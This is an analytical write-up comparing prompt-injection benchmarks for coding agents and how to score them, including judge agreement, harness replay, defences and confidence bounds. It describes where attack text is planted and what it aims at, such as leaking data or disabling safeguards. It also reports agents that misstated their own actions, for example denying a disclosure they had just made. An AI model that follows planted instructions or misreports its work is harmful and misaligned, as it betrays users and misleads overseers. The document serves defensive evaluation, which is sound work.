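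AgentCanary is much closer to a complete test environment. It has 496 tasks, each combining one of five sources of risk with one of seven kinds of harm. Each harness has its own launch adapter, and a fresh container records processes, file changes and network connections. A language model then scores the harm, the agent's awareness of the risk and, if there is a legitimate task, its completion.

AgentCanary scores harm avoidance and attack awareness separately, which is useful because an agent can avoid harm without noticing an attack. When the attack was in outside content, Claude Sonnet 4.5 scored above 95 out of 100 for avoiding harm but below 25 for awareness. However, most of these tasks involve e-mail, messages, finance or general office work, and AgentCanary has no separate category for project instruction files.

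The DecodingTrust-Agent platform is the largest of the four, with 1,998 indirect attacks, 1,878 direct attacks and 2,806 benign tasks across 14 areas of work, including coding. It can plant text in prompts, tools, skills and the surrounding environment. For each attack, a program checks the final state of the environment, for example whether private data reached the attacker's account. This is stronger evidence of an effect than a model's grading of the trace.

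Its results also show why developers need a separate attack success rate for coding tasks. Indirect attacks on Claude Code with Claude Sonnet 4.5 succeeded in 25.2% of all cases but 56.0% of coding cases. The platform connects agents to its simulated services through MCP, so it doesn't directly test how a harness discovers nested AGENTS.md files.

AMTSO's draft explains how to choose scenarios, confirm that they work, reset the environment, repeat runs and report uncertain results, but it has no ready-made test cases.

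| | Canary Commons | AgentCanary | DecodingTrust-Agent | AMTSO draft |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Size | 100 text cases | 496 tasks | 6,682 tasks | Guidelines only |
| Project instruction files | 10 cases on imported memory or workspace instructions | No separate category | No separate category | Repository files in general |
| Skills | 15 cases | 110 tasks | Yes | Yes |
| Tool outputs | 75 cases on documentation, issues, MCP and package instructions | Yes, often from e-mail, messages and files | Yes | Yes |
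| Web pages | No | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Main evidence | Expected behaviour for each case | A model's scores, based on the trace and system events | The final state of the environment | Logs, traces and other observable effects |

AMTSO wrote its draft for products that protect agents, so the draft doesn't give a product credit when the model refuses by itself. A test of the whole agent should count that refusal as a success, because the user is protected either way. Recording which part stopped the action is still useful, because changing the model later may remove the refusals but leave the harness's block in place.

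## Scoring the tests and reading the numbers

The tester computes an attack success rate from the traces. That rate depends on whether the tester counts every attempt at the injected action as a success or only those that take effect, and on whether the total includes runs in which the planted text never reached the model.

INFUSE, the command-line benchmark published in October 2026, shows how much such choices matter. It scored the same runs in two ways, compared one of the scores with human judgement, and repeated some of the attacks in Claude Code and Codex.

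### What INFUSE measured

Nguyen and colleagues wrote 40 tasks, such as fixing bugs, setting up dependencies and writing documentation. They also wrote 56 attack scenarios aimed at leaking data, altering it, gaining extra privileges, disabling safeguards or bringing in malicious packages. They planted the attack instructions in file names, file contents, configuration files, terminal output and archives. Each run had its own container. The harness, Mini-SWE-Agent, gave the model a single tool that runs one shell command per turn.

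The 19 models produced 41,824 attack runs, 26,220 without a defence and 15,604 with one. Eighteen of the models also did each task once with no attack.

GPT-4o-mini judged from the record of each run whether the injected text had influenced the agent's actions or decisions. Separately, a program checked the container for concrete evidence, such as a modified credential or a request to the attacker's address. Without defences, attacks succeeded in an average of 19.6% of runs according to the judge and 15.4% according to the container checks. These averages give every model equal weight, although the number of runs per model ranged from 94 to 1,977. Weighting by runs lowers the judge's average to about 19.2%.

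| Model | Attack succeeded (judge) | Attack succeeded (checks) | Task completed, no attack | Task completed under attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite | 41.9% | 36.2% | 92.5% | 69.3% |
| GPT-4o mini | 33.8% | 27.1% | 77.5% | 62.6% |
| GPT-5 | 26.3% | 25.8% | 92.5% | 94.3% |
| GPT-5.4 | 12.6% | 19.6% | 92.5% | 87.8% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 8.4% | 8.6% | 75.0% | 52.6% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 3.2% | 11.4% | 62.5% | 42.5% |

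Sonnet's 3.2% is the lowest rate in the benchmark, followed by 8.4% for Claude Haiku 4.5 and GPT-5 Nano. Nguyen and colleagues warn against reading Sonnet's rate as robustness, because each task had a spending limit that cut its runs short. An agent that stops early may not read the planted text or act on it, and the run then counts as a failed attack. The environment checks found evidence of success in 11.4% of Sonnet's runs, compared with the judge's 3.2%.

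GPT-5, by contrast, often treated injected instructions as steps the task required and carried them out alongside the user's work. It still completed the user's task in 94.3% of attacked runs, so a developer who checked only for task completion would have noticed nothing wrong in those runs.

Attack success also varied widely with the user's task. Averaged across models, attacks succeeded in 4.6% of runs on an image-processing task and 51.6% on a technical-writing task. The rate was 49.1% on one of the security tasks, so models don't reliably become more careful when the work is about security.

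No model refused in more than 1.0% of its runs. An agent can ignore a planted instruction without comment, so a low refusal rate doesn't show that models obeyed. A refusal isn't always a good result either. In an earlier set of 37,836 runs, the judge counted 100 refusals, and in 98 of them the agent failed to complete the user's task. Some agents stopped because they believed a false rule or error message in the planted text, and stopping the agent may be what the attacker wants.

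### When the judge and the checks disagree

The judge and the environment checks gave different results in about 11% of runs. The judge alone reported success in 3,367 runs, and the checks alone did so in 1,022. Nguyen and colleagues examined 50 of these disagreements. When only the judge reported success, the agent had usually adopted the attacker's goal or begun to act on it, but hadn't produced the evidence the checks required. When only the checks reported success, the agent had usually taken an ordinary action that happened to match the pattern, such as writing a file it would have written anyway.

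A marker that normal work would never produce prevents most errors of the second kind. The first kind depends partly on definitions, so a tester should report attempts and effects separately instead of choosing between the two scores.

The researchers also compared the judge with people. Three annotators labelled 219 runs without seeing the judge's decisions. The published rates correspond to the following counts for 215 of those runs:

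| | People: attack succeeded | People: attack failed |
|---|---|---|
| Judge: attack succeeded | 36 | 15 |
| Judge: attack failed | 24 | 140 |

The judge and the people agreed on 176 of the 215 runs, or 82%. That sounds good, but a judge that marked every attack as a failure would have agreed with them on 155 runs, or 72%, without reading anything. Cohen's kappa corrects for this. It compares the observed agreement, pₒ, with the agreement expected by chance, pₑ:

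κ = (pₒ − pₑ) / (1 − pₑ)

A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means agreement no better than chance. The judge reported success in 23.7% of runs and the people in 27.9%. If their labels were unrelated, they would agree on success in 0.237 × 0.279 = 6.6% of runs and on failure in 0.763 × 0.721 = 55.0%, so the agreement expected by chance, pₑ, is 61.6%. Kappa is then (0.819 − 0.616) / (1 − 0.616) = 0.53.

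A majority vote of three judges (GPT-4o-mini, Claude Haiku 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Flash) did much better, reaching a kappa of 0.92 with the human consensus. The human raters' kappa with one another was 0.85.

The 0.53 probably understates how well the single judge does on ordinary runs. The researchers chose 100 of the 219 runs because the committee had disagreed about them, whereas in a larger sample of 2,996 runs the three judges disagreed on only 9.1%. It is also unclear whether the single judge counts too many successes or too few. GPT-4o-mini missed 24 of the 60 successes that people found, which suggests that 19.6% is too low. But in the larger sample it reported success in 19.5% of runs, slightly more than the 17.6% reported by the committee's majority.

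The benchmark's average is therefore probably accurate to within a few percentage points, but the label on any single run is much less reliable. Wrong labels matter more in a small test. With 20 runs per cell, one wrong label moves the result by five points, so a person should read every run where the judge and the checks disagree.

### Judging the whole run

Agents also misreport their actions when nobody is attacking them. *An Evaluation of Data Leakage Risks in Tool-Using LLM Agents* (Baek, Noh and colleagues) describes a joint test without injections that the AI safety institutes of Singapore and South Korea published in June 2026. Three agents did 12 ordinary office and software tasks involving sensitive data, and a model judged each complete run, including the tool calls.

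In one run, an agent handling a refund noted that it must not tell the customer about internal risk flags. It listed the flags in its reply, then reported that it had not revealed them. In another run, an agent said a flight payment had gone through while the browser still showed the payment form, and added the unconfirmed flights to a real calendar.

In an injection test, an agent might similarly claim that it followed a planted instruction when it made no tool call. This is the reverse of the false refusals described earlier.

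A model could also complete a task correctly while acting unsafely. In Singapore's runs of a customer-service task about a late delivery, two of the three models met every correctness criterion but broke at least one safety rule in every run.

The two institutes marked a safety question "not applicable" if the agent never reached the step where it could have done harm. They left these cases out of the safety score and reported how common they were. For one model on one set of tasks, 19.1% of the safety questions were not applicable. The same method would suit INFUSE's shortened runs, which could count as untested instead of safe.

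The judge sometimes missed this distinction. In one case, an agent was supposed to summarise a project's issues while leaving out sensitive data, but it read only the issue titles. The judge praised this as an effective protection. The human reviewer marked the question as not applicable, because the agent had never seen the sensitive data.

People and the judge otherwise agreed on 99.3% of the criteria they compared in Singapore's runs and 95.6% in Korea's. We can't compare these percentages with INFUSE's kappa, because agents met most of the criteria, so chance agreement would be high. Agreement was probably higher because the institutes asked the judge about specific facts, such as whether any e-mail contained an API key, rather than whether the agent had disclosed anything sensitive. An injection test can do the same by asking whether a particular fake secret appears in a particular tool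 call.

Baek and colleagues also found that the institutes' results differed despite careful coordination. The institutes used the same tasks, models and judge but built their test systems independently. On Singapore's six tasks, one model finished 58.3% of runs without either kind of error in Singapore's system and 35.0% in Korea's.

### Replaying successful attacks in Claude Code and Codex

Nguyen and colleagues took attacks that had succeeded in Mini-SWE-Agent and repeated them in Claude Code and Codex CLI, keeping the model, task and attack the same. The attacks still succeeded in 102 of 456 cases (22.4%).

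| Harness and model | Cases replayed | Attack still succeeded | Task completed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Code, Claude Haiku 4.5 | 25 | 28.0% | 56.0% |
| Claude Code, GPT-4o mini | 122 | 18.9% | 20.5% |
| Claude Code, Gemini 3 Flash | 98 | 35.7% | 62.2% |
| Codex CLI, GPT-4o mini | 118 | 21.2% | 13.6% |
| Codex CLI, GPT-5 Nano | 43 | 9.3% | 46.5% |
| Codex CLI, GPT-5.4 | 50 | 16.0% | 56.0% |

Of the attacks that had already succeeded in Mini-SWE-Agent, 22.4% also succeeded in the second harness, so the figure isn't the overall attack success rate in these two products. The researchers didn't replay the attacks that had failed in Mini-SWE-Agent, and some of those might work in Claude Code.

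Let M mean that an attack succeeds in Mini-SWE-Agent, and C that it succeeds in Claude Code. The overall rate in Claude Code is

P(C) = P(C | M) × P(M) + P(C | not M) × P(not M)

For GPT-4o mini, 46.5% of the attacks in this group succeeded in Mini-SWE-Agent, and 18.9% of the successful attacks that were replayed succeeded again. If the replayed attacks were typical of the successful ones, they imply a contribution of about 8.8 percentage points to the overall rate. Nobody has measured how often the 53.5% that failed in Mini-SWE-Agent would succeed on replay, so the overall rate could be anywhere from about 9% to 62%, though the high end is implausible.

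The replay also doesn't show that Claude Code and Codex prevent almost four fifths of attacks. It included only runs where the attack had succeeded, and some of those would fail on a second try even in the same harness, because a model's behavior varies between runs and the judge makes mistakes. Some agents also completed few tasks. GPT-4o mini completed a fifth of them in Claude Code and a seventh in Codex, compared with 62.6% under attack in Mini-SWE-Agent across the whole benchmark, so some of its apparent resistance may again be inability.

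Still, the difference is large enough that a model's result means little without the name of its harness. The ranking of models may also change between harnesses. GPT-4o mini was far more vulnerable than Claude Haiku 4.5 in Mini-SWE-Agent, but a smaller share of the attacks that succeeded against it also worked in Claude Code. With only 25 cases for Haiku, that reversal could be due to chance.

### Warnings, labels and guard models

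Nguyen and colleagues used five models to test five defences on a deliberately difficult part of the benchmark, made up of 20 attacks and up to 10 tasks on which agents had been especially vulnerable.

| Defence | What it does | Attack success rate |
|---|---|---|
| None | | 58.2% |
| Explicit warnings | Tells the model to follow only the user's task, and repeats this after every tool output | 14.3% |
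| Labels | Marks where each tool output came from, with a short warning | 25.7% |
| Rewriting | Has the model paraphrase text to remove anything that sounds like an instruction | 41.9% |
| Llama Guard | A separate model blocks text it considers malicious | 44.0% |
| Qwen Guard | The same, with a different model | 43.8% |

Explicit warnings clearly did best, although the comparison isn't perfectly even. For four of the five models, the researchers tried the first three defences on only seven of the ten tasks. The missing tasks had lower attack success rates in the main benchmark, so leaving them out probably made the warnings look slightly worse. The fall of 43.9 points applies only to this difficult subset. A fall that large is impossible on the full benchmark, where the average rate was 19.6% to begin with.

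The warnings' effect on task completion varied widely by model. Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite's completion rate rose by 42.4 percentage points, presumably because it no longer abandoned its tasks to follow the attacker's instructions. GPT-4o mini's rate rose by 8.6 points, while Gemma 3 12B's fell by 16.9. A team would therefore need to measure the effect on its own model.

Task completion may also miss some failures. An agent told to ignore every instruction in a file might fix the bug but ignore the conventions in AGENTS.md. The benign cells in the test matrix are meant to reveal this.

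Both guard models were designed for conversations, and they missed most instructions embedded in files and command output. Commercial filters also flagged almost nothing in Shah's cloud-log tests. Rewriting lowered the average attack success rate but raised it for two of the five models.

Adapted versions of Progent and CaMeL did not measurably reduce the judge's rate. With Progent, the rate for Claude Sonnet 4.6 rose from 6.5% to 27.1%. Both systems had good results on AgentDojo, but this setting was very different. Mini-SWE-Agent proposes free-form shell commands, which are much harder to check than calls to named tools, and the researchers rebuilt only CaMeL's central idea.

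The scoring method may also explain part of the result. The judge counts an attack as successful once the agent adopts the attacker's goal, even if a permission check then blocks the command, so a defence that works by blocking an attack's effects can't get full credit.

Meta SecAlign, a version of Meta's Llama models trained to resist injections, cut the attack success rate from 25.8% to 11.5% for the smaller model and from 29.6% to 7.8% for the larger one.

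### What a clean result can show

Suppose an agent resists a planted instruction in all 20 runs. Its true failure rate, p, could still be well above zero. For n clean runs, the usual upper bound comes from the calculation used earlier for Claude Sonnet's 160 runs in LogJack, with 5% in place of 2.5%:

(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05, so p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n)

This is a one-sided 95% bound. If the true rate were above this bound, a result this good would occur less than 5% of the time.

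| Clean runs, with no failures | Highest true rate still compatible |
|---|---|
| 15 | 18% |
| 20 | 14% |
| 160 | 1.9% |
| 299 | Just under 1% |

For more than about 30 runs, 3 divided by n gives nearly the same answer. CapScope's 0 out of 15 for a request planted in a skill is compatible with a true rate of up to 18%.

For each adapter, the test matrix has eight cells with a forbidden request, or 24 cells for three adapters. If the true failure rate were 5% in every cell, each would have a 36% chance of showing no failures in 20 runs, so we would expect about nine of the 24 to show none by chance.

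Showing a rate below 1% in every cell would take 299 clean runs per cell, or 7,176 across all 24 cells. If one run in a cell failed, that cell would need 473 runs instead of 299. Combining the eight cells for one adapter requires fewer runs. If all 160 runs are clean, the average rate across those cells is below 1.9% with the same confidence. But one channel could still be weak, since seven cells at zero and one at 14% would also average less than 1.9%.

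Comparing two adapters takes more runs than people often expect. If each adapter is run 20 times and one fails 0 times while the other fails 4 times, the difference is not significant at the usual 5% level in Fisher's exact test, a standard test for small counts. With 0 and 5 failures, the difference is only just significant.

All of this assumes independent runs and, as in LogJack, repeats of one planted text don't count as different attacks.

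### Why fixed attacks understate a determined attacker

A fixed test suite measures the average attack success rate over the texts that happen to be in it, but an attacker needs only one text that works. Suppose a suite contains ten planted texts, and the agent ignores nine of them but follows the tenth in 20% of runs. The average success rate is 2%, but an attacker who finds the tenth text succeeds 20% of the time.

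Fixed attack texts also don't show what happens when an attacker responds to a defence. INFUSE's attacks were mostly hand-written, and nobody had revised them to get past the explicit warnings. Nguyen and colleagues didn't study attackers who adapt to the particular model they face. The 14.3% rate with explicit warnings is a fair measure for the attacks tested, but the rate could be much higher for an attacker who knew about the warnings.

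Repeated attempts also raise an attack's success rate. VentureBeat reports results from Anthropic's system card for Claude Opus 4.6, the February 2026 document describing the company's tests of the model. When the model operated a graphical interface without extra safeguards, a single attempt succeeded 17.8% of the time. By the 200th attempt, the success rate had reached 78.6% without the safeguards and 57.1% with them.

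If every attempt had an independent 17.8% chance of success, a success would have been almost certain long before the 200th attempt. The observed rate was lower, which suggests that the model resisted some scenarios almost completely and was much weaker in others, a difference that a single average also hides.

Fixed suites are still worth running after each update to a model or harness, because they show whether an old attack has started to succeed again. A developer learns little about new attacks from seeing the old ones fail.

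### Results for newer models

INFUSE tested models that are no longer the latest, and newer Claude models have done better in the tests Anthropic reports. Those tests differ from one system card to the next, so their figures aren't directly comparable.

| Claude model | Kind of test | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Opus 4.6 | Coding | No successes in 200 attempts |
| Fable 5 | Coding, with attacks that adapt | 0.41%, against 2.09% for Opus 4.8 |
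| Opus 5 | Browser | No successes in 129 scenarios |
| Opus 5 | Gray Swan's benchmark, after 15 attempts | 2.0%, against 5.5% for Opus 4.8 |
| Opus 5.5 | All the injection tests in its card | Similar to Opus 5, or better |

The Fable 5 figures come from a summary by Digital Applied (2026), a consultancy, and the Opus 5 figures from The Decoder's *Opus 5 may have solved browser-based prompt injection*. The last row comes from Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Opus 5.5, published on September 22. Anthropic has since introduced newer models in *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026), published on November 9.

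The headline about solving the problem in browsers overstates the result. By the formula above, zero successes in 129 independent scenarios are compatible with a true rate of up to 2.3% in scenarios of the same kind. Readers can't interpret the 0.41% for Fable 5 without knowing whether it is a share of attempts or of scenarios. Each scenario allowed 200 attempts, so these would be very different results.

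Resisting injections is a separate property from refusing users' harmful requests. Anthropic reports that Opus 5.5 did at least as well as Opus 5 on every injection test, but refused malicious requests less often than any other model in its agent tests.

The figures given earlier for GPT-5.6 Sol and Gemini 3 Pro are not directly comparable with the Claude results in the table, because the attacks, the number of attempts and the harnesses all differ. A team choosing between these products would need to run the same attacks on each, with the permissions it plans to grant.
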